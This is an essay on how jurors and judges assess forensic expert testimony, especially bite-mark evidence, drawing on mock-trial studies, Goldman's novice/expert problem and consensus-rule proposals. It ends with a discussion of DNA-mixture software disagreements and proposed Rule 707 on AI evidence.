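Jurors who hear a concession that mistakes happen still need an error rate to know how often. In an experiment that CSAFE summarizes, 900 people read about a convenience store robbery in which the only link to the defendant was either a fingerprint or a voice comparison. Some also received an instruction about error rates.

Participants convicted less often on voice evidence than on fingerprint evidence, so they did not believe every expert equally. The error-rate instruction reduced guilty votes in the fingerprint cases but not in the voice cases. Participants may have doubted voice comparison from the start because it was unfamiliar, and so learned something new only about fingerprints.

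A remedy can lower conviction rates without helping jurors tell strong evidence from weak. Suppose jurors convict 60 percent of the time on both kinds of evidence. A warning that lowers both rates to 40 percent has only made them more skeptical. A useful warning would lower the rate for weak evidence and leave the rate for strong evidence unchanged. Researchers can distinguish these effects only by testing the warning on both kinds of evidence.

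Telling jurors how an examiner scored on proficiency tests comes closer to giving them a useful warning. Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (described in CSAFE, 2020) gave 1,398 people a mock trial that depended on a bite mark or a fingerprint. The scores came from blind tests hidden in the examiner's ordinary work. Participants convicted less often when they heard a poor score than when they heard none, but a perfect score did not increase convictions. In a second study with 1,420 people, cross-examination about a poor score reduced guilty votes further.

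Jurors here responded to a real difference between examiners, as a court would want. The perfect score may have changed nothing because people assume an expert witness is good at the job unless they hear otherwise, an assumption that favors experts nobody has tested.

People use test scores only roughly. In another mock trial, with a nationally representative sample of Americans, a fingerprint examiner's score affected how much weight people gave the match, but the type of error behind the score did not. The type should matter a great deal. Two examiners could each get 10 of 100 comparisons wrong, one by missing ten true matches and the other by declaring ten false ones. Every match the first examiner declared was right. A juror who hears an examiner declare a match therefore needs to know which type of error that examiner made on the test, and the overall score doesn't show this.

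### Cross-examination and opposing experts

Courts have often admitted doubtful expert testimony because the defense can cross-examine the expert. Experiments offer mixed evidence that this safeguard works. In the 2009 hair study by McQuiston-Surrett and Saks, jurors who learned of the method's limits, through cross-examination or from the judge, were as sure that the defendant had left the hair as jurors who did not. In Koehler's shoeprint study, an expert lost influence when he volunteered the risk of error to the lawyer who had called him, but not when the other side raised it. Garrett and Mitchell found that conceding the risk weakened the examiner's testimony whichever side raised it.

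The topic of cross-examination seems to affect how jurors weigh expert testimony. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, Thompson and Scurich had a bite-mark expert admit under questioning that his conclusion rested on subjective judgment, or that he had known facts about the case that could have biased him. After either admission, jurors found him less credible and were less likely to convict.

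An expert could protect himself against the charge of bias by following a procedure that kept potentially biasing information from him. Jurors were right to value such a procedure, but it does not make bite-mark comparison itself any more accurate, so it could restore unwarranted trust in the method.

The clearest evidence that cross-examination can improve judgment comes from *Individual versus group decision making*. For this study, psychologists staged a civil trial with two opposing experts, one of whom presented much stronger research. They varied which side had the stronger research, so jurors could not get the right answer just by favoring the plaintiff or the defense. All participants heard the lawyers question the experts about matters such as credentials, and half also heard questions that exposed flaws in the research.

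Jurors who heard about the flaws were more likely to side with the stronger expert. They had become better at judging which expert was stronger, rather than more suspicious of both. Unexpectedly, during deliberation, jurors who had reached the right answer persuaded others more successfully when they talked about the experts themselves than about the research. Credentials can therefore help a jury reach the right verdict, provided that at least one juror has already worked out which expert to believe.

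The lawyer in that experiment knew what was wrong with the research, but defense lawyers in many bite-mark cases did not. An opposing expert can supply that knowledge. CSAFE (2025) describes a study in which Mitchell and Garrett tested three kinds of defense expert on 1,716 adults in a mock robbery trial. One explained the weaknesses of fingerprint comparison in general, another called the comparison in this case inconclusive, and the third said the print was not the defendant's. The third was the most effective. CSAFE reports that only 32 percent of participants who heard this expert voted to convict.

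CSAFE's account suggests that a defense expert may educate jurors better than cross-examination does. People who strongly disliked the idea of acquitting a guilty person were less inclined to believe the defense expert, unless the expert had excluded the defendant.

However, more acquittals do not necessarily mean more accurate verdicts. The mock trial had no correct verdict, and fingerprint examiners make far fewer false matches than forensic dentists do. If jurors discount a good match as readily as a bad one whenever someone disputes it, the defense expert has made them more skeptical without helping them judge how reliable the evidence is.

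An exclusion carries much less weight when the prosecution's examiner reports it. In Garrett and Mitchell's first study, participants who heard about an exclusion thought the defendant no less likely to be guilty than did those who heard no fingerprint evidence. They may have assumed that the prosecution had other evidence.

Real cases are consistent with these findings. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases*, published in April 2026, counts 60 cases in which judges or juries convicted people now known to be innocent despite fingerprint evidence of medium or high strength in their favor. In 52 of them, an examiner had excluded the defendant as the source of a print. An exclusion does not prove innocence, because somebody else may have left that print on another day. But the researchers rated the fingerprint evidence as strongly favorable to the defendant in 19 of the 60 cases.

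These figures do not fit the idea that people accept whatever a forensic expert tells them. If people did, an examiner who cleared a defendant would be as persuasive as one who implicated him. The 60 cases can't show how often juries ignore exclusions, since a defendant acquitted because of fingerprint evidence would not appear on a list of exonerations.

### Teaching jurors before they hear the expert

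Lawyers do not always expose a weak expert, so some researchers have tried teaching jurors directly. The Florida group made a video of about four and a half minutes on how to evaluate forensic testimony. *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors Evaluate Forensic Expert* reports that mock jurors who had watched it rated an expert and his testimony lower. The researchers took this to mean that the jurors had recognized the expert's violations of good practice.

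Jurors who rate a bad expert lower after watching a training video may well have learned its lesson, but a video that made them distrust every expert would also lower that rating. The video is worth showing in court only if jurors still trust an expert who stays within the evidence.

In research on mitochondrial DNA evidence reported in the NIJ Journal, 480 mock jurors tried several aids, and 92 percent said that notebooks containing the expert's slides had helped them remember and understand the case. This is weaker evidence than a test of their understanding, because people who feel that they understand an expert may only have found the explanation satisfying. An expert's unsupported claim would also look as neat in the notebooks as a sound one.

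### Whether judges do better

*Daubert* (1993) made judges responsible for checking the science before jurors hear it. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges, asking how they would apply each of the *Daubert* factors and assessing whether their answers showed a clear understanding.

Only 6 percent of the judges clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong, and 4 percent clearly understood error rates. Far more understood peer review (71 percent) and general acceptance (82 percent).

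The judges thus did best on the factors that let them defer to other experts and worst on those that require them to assess the evidence themselves.

Kovera and McAuliff (2000) tested judges' decisions, because a judge who misunderstands a term in an interview may still rule well. They gave 144 Florida judges a description of an expert's psychological study in a civil case. As in the later work with jurors, the study was either sound or had one of three flaws: no control group, a confound, or experimenters who knew what result to expect. Kovera and McAuliff also varied whether the study had passed peer review.

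Fewer than one in five judges would have admitted the expert, a psychologist in a civil case. Neither the study's flaws nor peer review affected their decisions, so they would have kept a sound study from the jury about as readily as a flawed one. In real criminal cases, judges admitted testimony from dentists and hair examiners much more readily.

Both studies are more than 25 years old, and judges have since had the 2009 and 2016 reports to learn from. Garrett and three colleagues surveyed 164 judges from 39 states about their training and their views of forensic methods. The judges had all attended programs at the National Judicial College, so they were probably more interested in training than most. CSAFE's *Mt. Everest* (2021) notes that most judges still lack a scientific background and that nobody knows how well extra training works.

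Judges interviewed for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* disagreed about whether experts may give an opinion in court without the data behind it. One said no. A second had struggled with the question, because experts are supposed to answer what the lawyers ask, and suggested putting the basis for the opinion in the written report. A third said that an opinion without reasons amounts to "it is because I said it is", which *Daubert* does not allow.

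Three judges are too few to represent the profession, and the third judge's answer does not rule out an expert who gives reasons but no data, as the dentists in *Marx* did.

The second judge's suggestion would help only if experts' reports contained the right information. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, published in November 2026, examined the expert reports and testimony in an Australian case that involved several forensic fields. The experts tended to omit or skim over important matters, particularly their ability to do the task and whether other experts would agree with them. Researchers give mock jurors a test score or an error rate, but jurors and judges in real trials often have to decide without one, however well they might have used it.

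## Which signs of expertise misled, and whether deference was the cause

Jurors and judges who have no error rate to go on must judge an expert by other signs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked which signs a novice can reasonably use when two experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, assumed that novices have no time to become experts and no opinion of their own on the subject that they would trust. He listed five kinds of evidence they might use:

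- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who know the field, including those behind degrees and certificates
- signs that interests or biases have affected an expert's opinion
- the experts' past records of being right or wrong

Goldman also distinguished experts, who know many truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions, from reputational experts, whom many people believe to be experts, correctly or not. The dentists who testified about bite marks were real experts on teeth, but the tests of examiners give little reason to think their expertise extended to identifying people from bruises.

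### Arguments that jurors could partly check

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if novices can check it from their own knowledge, and esoteric if they cannot. Bite-mark testimony contained both kinds. Jurors could see how well the teeth fitted the wound, but not how rare such a fit was. Those who confirmed the fit might well have felt that they had checked the dentist's whole argument, even though they had no way to check the claim about rarity.

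Novices who cannot follow an expert's argument can still see whether the expert answers objections to it. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, Goldman thinks novices have some reason to believe the first knows more. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, which a witness can learn through coaching.

Watching experts argue helps jurors only if somebody raises objections, and it works badly when the right answer is that nobody can tell. At Steven Mark Chaney's trial, John McDowell called his comparisons inconclusive, while Jim Hales claimed a match and gave a figure of one in a million. McDowell had less to present, and a juror could easily have mistaken his caution for a lack of skill.

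### What a certificate certified

Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because established authorities certify trainees who have mastered what those authorities consider the field's fundamental methods and who accept what they consider its basic facts.

Jurors could learn from an American Board of Forensic Odontology certificate that other forensic dentists approved of the witness's training, but not how often the witness was right, because nobody had established that for the candidates or their examiners. Suppose ten dentists who wrongly believe that bite marks in skin accurately record the teeth that made them start a certifying board. They test candidates on comparing bite marks with dental models, and pass those who reach the same answers as they do. A candidate who writes that no bruise can identify anyone will probably fail. After 30 years the board may have 100 carefully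 trained members who all share the founders' mistake.

PCAST made a similar point about certificates, but Goldman also explains when they are informative. If outsiders have confirmed that certain experts are usually right, people trained by those experts have probably acquired some of the same ability. A dental degree has this support because patients find out whether treatment stopped their toothache. Reidar Sognnaes's credentials in the *Marx* case were good reason to trust him about dentistry and dental records, but they did not show that he could identify a living person from a wound.

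This doubt extends beyond forensic dentistry. Goldman cites a 1994 critique by Robyn Dawes, who questioned how much expertise lay behind the mental health professions' many credentials.

### When agreement adds nothing

Three dentists agreed that Marx had made the bite. The more likely they were to agree even if they were wrong, the less their agreement adds to one dentist's opinion.

Goldman shows this with the same kind of ratio as the Bayes factor. Let H be the claim that the defendant made the bite. When an expert X accepts H, the strength of that evidence is:

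P(X accepts H, if H is true) / P(X accepts H, if H is false)

When a second expert Y agrees, a novice multiplies this by another ratio:

P(Y accepts H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y accepts H, if X does and H is false)

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so multiplying by it changes nothing. The ratio is still 1 if Y follows X only 80 percent of the time, provided that Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement then adds no evidence, even if Y is right as often as X.

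The effect can be large. Take again a suspect who is one of ten equally likely biters, and dentists who each recognize the true biter 80 percent of the time and wrongly match an innocent person 17 percent of the time. The table gives the probability that the suspect is the biter:

| Dentists who declare a match | Each judges independently | The others merely follow the first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 34% | 34% |
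| Two | 71% | 34% |
| Three | 92% | 34% |

Real dentists fall somewhere between these columns. When researchers gave certified dentists the same photographs, the dentists often disagreed, so they were not simply copying one another. But each side in a trial chooses its experts from an almost limitless pool, as the law professor Edward Cheng points out in *The Consensus Rule* (2022), so jurors do not hear a random sample of dentists. If a prosecutor consulted six dentists and called only the three who saw a match, the jurors would hear unanimous testimony even though the six had disagreed.

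Dentists who examine a bite mark independently can still make the same mistake, because they are judging the same wound. If an innocent man's teeth happen to fit it, every careful dentist will see the fit. Their agreement makes a careless reading less likely, but doesn't rule out a coincidental fit or reduce the chance of one.

Agreement across the whole profession has a similar weakness, because its members may not have formed their views independently. Goldman thinks it is extremely common for people in one field to have learned, directly or indirectly, from the same person. Earlier court rulings had also shaped what many forensic dentists believed.

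### Interests and sincere confidence

An expert's interests are among the easier things for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A defense lawyer can ask a dentist about his fees and how often he testifies for the prosecution.

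A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to expose, because a second expert from the same field probably has it too. Goldman warns, for example, that researchers may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to protect their funding. A government post can also make a witness look neutral. A juror could have found Hales, who worked for the county, more reassuring than a private dentist paid by the defense.

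Jurors who look for signs of lying will not find any in an expert who is sincerely mistaken. People learn when to doubt themselves by finding out that they were wrong. A weather forecaster who predicts rain knows by the next evening whether it fell, but a dentist who names the wrong man may hear only that the jury convicted him, and will probably be more confident in the next case. Richard Souviron may have believed the testimony against Charles McCrory that he later withdrew.

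Confidence is a useful sign of expertise in fields where people find out about their mistakes, as forecasters and plumbers do. Jurors are used to trusting confidence in such people, and this misleads them in court. Cheng describes experiments in which laypeople preferred explanations that sounded certain, even when these contained false details. He also quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who wrote that "distance leads to enchantment", meaning that the farther people are from the research, the more certain its results look to them. Jurors in a bite-mark trial were far removed from the few small tests that might have made them doubt the evidence.

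### A record of convictions

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Few people could judge it now, but on that day anyone there could see whether it was right. A novice could recognize, without learning astronomy, that somebody who made many such predictions correctly knew something others did not.

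A claim about who bit a murder victim is usually hard to check, even after the trial. The dentist's testimony helps produce the verdict, so a more persuasive dentist will seem to have a better record even if he is no more accurate. Suppose a dentist declares a match in 100 trials and is wrong in 30 of them. If juries convict in 90 percent of the trials whether or not he is right, they convict 27 innocent people. The dentist can truthfully say that juries convicted in 90 of his 100 cases, and he, the prosecutor and the next judge may all take this to mean that he was right 90 percent of the time, when he was right only 70 percent of the time.

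Researchers used the same circular reasoning when they tested dentists on bites from old cases and presumed that the convicted defendants had made them. Only DNA testing provided an independent check, and it did so in only some cases.

Courts could use an expert's track record when they had one. In *Ege v. Yukins*, a federal court rejected Allan Warnick's testimony partly because several of his other cases had collapsed. But Goldman notes that jurors cannot leave the courtroom to look into a witness's past, so they depend on the lawyers to do it.

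Philosophers disagree about whether novices should approach the novice/expert problem as Goldman does. He and his successors had novices assess the experts rather than the issue itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that they did so because experts' training gives them too great an advantage, but it argues for abandoning the problem. Bite-mark trials point to a simpler difficulty. Goldman asks which of two experts to believe, and in many of these trials the right answer was neither. Jurors did not need to choose between the dentists to question whether anyone had ever tested them.

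### Whether people deferred too much

Excessive trust in experts may not explain why jurors and judges accepted unvalidated forensic science. If it did, they would have decided differently had they been more skeptical, but trial records rarely show this. Experiments with mock jurors do not show that jurors generally believe whatever an expert says, and there is also evidence for other explanations.

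One possible explanation other than deference is that the defense had less money. The 2009 committee noted that prosecutors usually have the advantage in getting experts, and jurors who heard only one dentist may have responded sensibly to one-sided evidence. But Marx, Milone and Chaney all had dentists on their side, and Milone had four against the prosecution's three. More money would also have helped only so much, because a lawyer in 1987 could hire a dentist to say that the method was unproven but had little more than a few small studies to show the jury.

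Some experts appear to have been dishonest. The video of Michael West's examination in the Jimmie Duncan case is hard to explain as an honest mistake. FBI hair examiners who wrote cautious reports and then made stronger claims in court may also have known they were overstating the evidence. But dishonesty cannot explain why dentists did poorly in tests, where they had every reason to get the right answer. Juries would still have heard many wrong matches if only honest experts had testified.

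Precedent explains much of what judges did. A court that admitted bite-mark evidence because other courts had done so was deferring to other judges rather than to dentists, and the method spread this way to courts that never examined it. Precedent does not explain *Marx*, where the judges acknowledged that no science of identifying people from bites had been established but upheld the testimony anyway.

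Jurors may also have trusted their own eyes. The courts in *Marx* and *Bundy* thought that visible evidence protected people from relying too heavily on experts, and the courts may have been partly right about how jurors reason. Jurors who already believe that everyone's teeth are different, and who see a model fit a wound, can conclude who made it with little help from a dentist. Their mistake is the common belief that each person's teeth are unique, and a warning not to trust experts would not correct it. Nearly everyone in Garrett and Mitchell's experiment believed that fingerprints are unique, and many people probably believe the same about teeth.

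An experiment could separate trust in the dentist from trust in the exhibits. Researchers could show mock jurors a model that fits the wound well or badly, and have the dentist declare either a match or an exclusion. Jurors who defer to the dentist would accept a declared match even when the model plainly did not fit. Those who judge the fit themselves would reject that match, and might also convict when the model fit well but the dentist had declared an exclusion.

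All these causes could operate in a single trial. The evidence supports a narrower claim than that jurors were generally gullible. When an expert testified about how rare a match was, jurors could only defer or reject the testimony. Lawyers and judges could have told them that nobody knew how rare it was, but seldom did.

### Why civil courts were stricter

The 2009 committee observed that courts were more lenient about scientific evidence in criminal cases than in civil ones. Judges rarely excluded the prosecution's experts, and appeals courts seemed more willing to second-guess trial judges about scientific evidence in civil cases. This suggests that being unable to assess the science was not the only reason judges admitted bite-mark evidence, since that should have made them equally lenient in civil cases.

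*Rosen v. Ciba-Geigy* (1996), which Cheng discusses, shows how strict a civil court could be even with an eminent expert. A man who had a heart attack while using a nicotine patch sued its maker. His expert, Harry Fozzard, was a former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago and a former editor of a leading journal on circulation. The trial judge excluded Fozzard's testimony, and a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner, agreed that it lacked scientific rigor. In the same decade, the highest courts of Minnesota and Mississippi were much less strict with bite-mark evidence, accepting it without examining any research on its accuracy. As state courts, they were not bound to follow the federal rule.

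When Cheng was preparing his article, Georgia's statutes treated expert evidence differently in criminal and civil cases. Expert opinion in a criminal case "shall always be admissible", while civil cases had a test much like *Daubert*. Elsewhere the same rule usually covered both. Cheng suspects that politics explains the looser treatment of expert evidence in criminal cases, because strict rules in civil cases help corporate defendants and loose rules in criminal cases help prosecutors. He cites research by Eric Helland suggesting that a judge's political and demographic background has a significant effect on *Daubert* rulings.

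Factors other than politics may also explain why judges treat experts differently in civil and criminal cases. The 2009 committee pointed out that both sides are more likely to have experts in a civil case, so the judge hears better criticism of each. Judges may also be more reluctant to exclude an expert when doing so could free a murder defendant they believe to be dangerous than when it could defeat a claim for money. And they may be more wary of a new theory about a drug than of a forensic method they have seen in court for 20 years.

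Judges' inability to evaluate science cannot alone explain the contrast between civil and criminal cases, because federal judges have the same scientific training and apply the same Rule 702 in both. Strictness also does not show that they understood the science better. The Florida judges who assessed a psychologist's study were about as strict with the sound version as with the flawed ones.

A judge who cannot tell good science from bad must still make a ruling. Judges in doubt have more often ruled against the expert in civil cases and for the prosecution in criminal cases. Allen (2015), in *A Note To My Philosophical Friends About Expertise And Legal Systems*, warns against treating expert evidence purely as a problem of knowledge, because concerns about how to run trials, govern well and enforce the law also influence the rules for such evidence. Better scientific training for judges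 would not by itself change which side gets the benefit of the doubt.

### Teaching jurors

Proposals for reform differ in how much they expect laypeople to understand. Joseph Miller and Ronald Allen argued in 1993 that an expert can either educate jurors until they can reach their own conclusion or give them a conclusion to which they defer. Miller and Allen favored education, which fits better with the idea that jurors decide cases by reasoning about the evidence. Judges already tell jurors something similar. Oklahoma's standard instruction tells them that they are "not required to surrender" their own judgment to an expert's.

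Cheng objects that a trial is far too short to teach jurors the science. Students spend years learning enough to follow a scientific dispute, while jurors get a few hours of instruction from experts who contradict each other. Education also requires some deference, because pupils have to believe much of what a teacher tells them. Allen conceded in 1994 that some cases might take months of teaching.

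For bite marks, however, jurors could have learned the crucial point quickly. A match means little until someone knows how many other people would also match, and nobody had found that out. A dentist who had to teach jurors the basis for his opinion would have had to admit this.

An expert can explain part of an argument well and still leave out its weakest step. The dentists in *Marx* taught the judge how the teeth and the wound were similar, but not how rare such a similarity was. Education protects jurors only if someone makes sure it covers the weakest step.

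### Giving the decision to someone with training

Scott Brewer doubted in 1998 that non-experts could choose rationally between experts. *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024) summarizes his argument that judges and jurors who do not understand the science fall back on credentials, reputation and demeanor, so their choice between experts is arbitrary. Brewer held that such a decision violates "intellectual due process", the principle that courts owe people decisions backed by adequate reasons. He was especially wary of demeanor because, as Goldman reports, lawyers pay well for witnesses with the right manner.

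Brewer proposed that the same person should have both the legal authority to decide and a grasp of the basic tools of scientific analysis. This person might be a specially trained judge or juror, a member of a science court, or an official in an agency with scientists on its staff.

Goldman is less pessimistic than Brewer, arguing that novices can have good reasons to think an expert has good reasons without knowing what the expert's reasons are. A measured record of success would justify this trust. Bite-mark analysis has no such record, so Brewer's doubts are hard to answer there.

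Someone with Brewer's training would probably have asked the dentists for a control group or an error rate. That takes general knowledge of statistics, which a person can learn without joining the profession. But the practical objections are serious. Cheng notes that specialist judges conflict with the American preference for judges and juries who hear every kind of case. Defendants in serious criminal cases have a right to a jury, and a court that selected jurors for their scientific training would weaken the jury's claim to represent the community. A little training can also produce false confidence. Cheng thinks it did so in *Rosen*, where Posner felt able to correct a cardiologist about heart disease.

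### Following the experts' consensus

Cheng proposes that courts stop asking laypeople scientific questions. In a lawsuit over a drug, jurors would decide whether the relevant scientific community believes the drug causes a disease, instead of deciding for themselves whether it does. If the community believes so, jurors would treat that belief as established fact. Cheng argues that people without scientific training can answer this question because it concerns what a group of people think. Jurors could use reports from scientific bodies, reviews of the research, and witnesses who describe their colleagues' views.

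Cheng's proposal resembles *Frye*, but the jury, not the judge, identifies the expert consensus. The jury must follow that consensus, which can concern facts as well as methods. If there is none, the jurors still hear the evidence and decide for themselves. A defendant facing a disputed method would therefore lose the protection that *Frye* offers in principle.

Cheng's rule has clear advantages where researchers have studied a question thoroughly, because a single unusual witness could no longer make scientists seem evenly divided. But the rule depends on choosing the right community.

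### Whose consensus counts

The rule would not have helped Chaney at his trial in 1987. If the relevant community was forensic dentists, and most of them accepted the method by then, the jurors would have had to treat it as established that a dentist can identify a biter. They could still have questioned whether Hales had done the comparison properly, but not whether anyone could do it, so Chaney's position would have been worse. If the relevant community was research scientists, there would have been no consensus, because few had looked at the question, and the jury would have decided as it did.

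Cheng accepts that his rule would have let bite-mark experts testify unchecked in those years, but he argues that no other rule did better and that courts can hardly be blamed for a weakness no one knew about. But Ron Fearnhead had warned against such evidence in 1960, and the judges in *Marx* themselves noted the lack of systematic experiments.

Cheng would generally have courts follow the relevant community even when it is a guild with unscientific beliefs. He thinks laypeople cannot reliably recognize bad science and that exceptions tend to ruin good rules. He cites research on predicting whether people will be dangerous, in which simple statistical formulas were more accurate than clinicians' judgment, and letting clinicians override the formulas made the predictions worse.

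The comparison does not suit bite marks, because nobody had measured how accurate the consensus of forensic dentists was. Researchers had measured the accuracy of those formulas, so they could tell that the exceptions did harm. A court that followed the dentists' consensus without exceptions could not tell whether it was following a good rule or a bad one.

Cheng thinks forensic science has been divided since the 2009 and 2016 reports, with a new consensus emerging. He says courts no longer owe deference to the traditional examiners, but judges should not exclude their testimony merely because outside scientists object. He would let jurors decide while reformers try to persuade the examiners. Once a forensic field has included the reports' recommendations in its accreditation standards, he would again defer to work that follows those standards. But forensic dentists have already softened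 their wording on bite marks, and that could win back a court's deference before anyone has shown that the method works.

Waiting for a profession to change also harms defendants. Chaney was still in prison when the 2009 report came out, 22 years after his conviction.

The sociologist Robert Evans (2022) replied to Cheng in an article also called *The Consensus Rule*. He agrees that courts should start from what an expert community believes, but doubts that jurors can easily identify either the community or the belief. Many practical problems fall between disciplines, so jurors would have to choose between communities that contradict each other. His example is fingerprinting, where examiners defend the method's reliability and academic critics say that nobody has established it. A lawyer can also find a consensus by asking for a weaker claim, since more dentists will agree that a suspect's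 teeth could have made a mark than that they did.

Evans would have judges settle these matters at a pretrial hearing and then tell the jury what the experts believe and how firmly. Caudill and colleagues, who develop the idea, expect judges to get better at recognizing consensus as they hear more cases, and cite a study of Finnish judges who dealt repeatedly with medical controversies. Social scientists who know how a field works could testify along with its members. If the judge found no consensus, *Daubert* would still apply, so the defendant would keep the protection that Cheng's rule removes.

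Moving the decision to judges leaves open whose views they should seek. The prosecutor in *People v. Dean* urged the judge to consult only people trained in bite-mark analysis, and prosecutors could make the same argument at a hearing under Evans's proposal.

The solution is to choose the expert community according to the question. Dentists are the right people to ask how teeth wear down, or which dental work left a particular gap. To find out how often dentists name the wrong biter, the relevant experts are people who design and analyze tests of human error. Forensic dentists can help make those tests realistic, but years of practice don't qualify them to estimate the error rate, because practice never reveals it.

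Research scientists have their own interests and blind spots, and Cheng is right that outsiders can miss practical details. But forensic dentists can answer outsiders' criticism in a way a judge can follow, by producing a sound test with good results. The outsiders had no comparable way to answer a dentist who relied on 20 years of experience.

If the court in *Marx* had asked statisticians the question about error in 1975, they would have had to say that nobody knew. The judges would then have had to decide whether the missing research should count against the prosecution or the defendant. Judges can decide that without a scientist, because it is a question about the burden of proof.

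## What the forensic record suggests for trusting AI as an expert

American courts already hear conclusions reached by computer programs, most notably software that interprets mixed DNA. Judges and jurors can't follow its calculations, just as they couldn't check a dentist's reading of a bruise. The two leading programs have disagreed in real cases.

### How software interprets a DNA mixture

A laboratory reads a person's DNA at about 20 places, called loci. Everyone has two variants at each locus, one from each parent, and an instrument shows them as peaks on a chart. One person's DNA is easy to read, but when several people have handled the same object, it may be unclear which peaks came from the same person. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for NIST, compares this to several fingerprints left on top of one another. In a very small sample, real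 peaks can also go missing and false ones can appear.

The Federal Judicial Center's *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, a guide from the federal courts' research agency, explains how the software deals with this. The two programs that American laboratories use most, STRmix and TrueAllele, work in broadly the same way:

1. An analyst enters the data and some settings, including how many people contributed to the sample.
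2. The program proposes a DNA profile for each contributor and works out how likely that combination is to produce the observed peaks.
3. It changes the proposal and tries again, many times over, to learn which combinations explain the peaks well.
4. It compares the results with the suspect's profile and reports a likelihood ratio.

likelihood ratio = P(sample's profile, if the suspect contributed) / P(sample's profile, if he did not)

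This ratio is the same kind as the Bayes factor. Suppose that at one locus the program assigns a 60 percent probability to a contributor having a certain pair of variants. The suspect has that pair, and so does 3 percent of the population. The ratio at that locus is 0.60 / 0.03 = 20. The program multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so three loci like this one would give 8,000. A ratio below 1 is evidence against the suspect having contributed, and a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

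The result still depends on the analyst's settings. A mixture of four people's DNA can look like a mixture of two or three, and entering the wrong number of contributors can change the result. The programs also tend to assume that the contributors are unrelated, which is a poor assumption if two brothers handled the same gun. The software always reports a ratio, even for a bad sample, and a second run on the same data can give a slightly different one.

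The code can contain mistakes too. New York City's laboratory once used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and outside auditors found problems in its code that mattered in individual cases. Developers often argue that their code is a trade secret, but judges gave defense lawyers and the public access to this program's code.

### Two programs and one package of drugs

In a federal drug case in California, the defendant asked for DNA tests on two packages. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, compared the results from two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, for one of the packages. STRmix calculated that the DNA profile was 24 times as likely if the defendant had not contributed to the sample as if he had. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison.

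Both programs' results were evidence that the defendant's DNA was not on the package, but the difference in strength could matter. Suppose the other evidence put the odds at 10 to 1 that his DNA was there. The STRmix result would reduce the probability to 29 percent, and the weakest TrueAllele result would reduce it to less than 1 in 100,000.

Such a gap arises partly because small differences multiply across loci. The lower TrueAllele figure is 50,000 times the STRmix one, and an average difference of about 1.7 times at each of 21 loci is enough to produce that. Thompson traced the gap to differences in how the programs modeled the data and how much of it they used, and to an improvised procedure that TrueAllele applied at some loci. He concluded that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

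Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, disagreed. In a commentary on Thompson's article, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023) blamed a single setting. Laboratories usually set STRmix to ignore peaks below a threshold height, because small peaks may be noise. In this case STRmix used 24 peaks and TrueAllele used 210. When Perlin and colleagues reran STRmix with lower and higher thresholds, its ratio against the defendant ranged from about 3 to 30.5 million.

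They took this to show that STRmix agrees with TrueAllele when it has enough data. But their figures do not rise steadily with the data. STRmix gave 30.5 million with 38 peaks and only 4.8 million with 54. The test also shows that a laboratory's choice of threshold can change the strength of the evidence by a factor of millions, and a juror who heard only the final number would not know that anyone had made a choice.

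The number of contributors was also in dispute. Thompson argued that the laboratory should report separate ratios for two and for three contributors. Kalafut (2023), in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping"*, replied that the calculation should combine the possibilities into one ratio. Kalafut's co-authors included people who had worked on STRmix, so developers of both programs took part. No judge had to settle the dispute. Prosecutors dropped the more serious charge because of the DNA evidence, and the defendant pleaded guilty to a lesser one.

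In the New York murder case that led PCAST to meet both developers, STRmix reportedly linked the defendant to the sample at one threshold and excluded him at a slightly lower one. This account comes from Cybergenetics, which sells the competing program TrueAllele, but it describes the same weakness.

Such disagreements are uncommon. In *A tale of two PG systems* (2024), Susan Greenspoon and colleagues at Virginia's forensic laboratory ran 48 mock samples, each with two to four contributors, through both programs. In about 91 percent of 152 comparisons, the programs agreed on whether the evidence supported a person's presence, counted against it, or was inconclusive.

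Researchers can test this software by mixing DNA from known people and seeing whether the program identifies them. The size of the ratio is harder to check. Butler and colleagues write that for any given sample "there is no single, true likelihood ratio", since the number depends on assumptions. Researchers can still check a program's ratios in bulk. If the ratios are right, at most one in 1,000 people who did not contribute should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. But checking a ratio of 1.2 million this way would take more than a million real samples. Perlin and colleagues used the program's own model to calculate an error rate of 1 in 222 million for the drug case, but nobody has counted errors in anywhere near that many samples.

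### Proposed Rule 707

An analyst usually presents the output of DNA software in court, so Rule 702 applies. The rules are less clear when no expert witness presents a program's output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarizes an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

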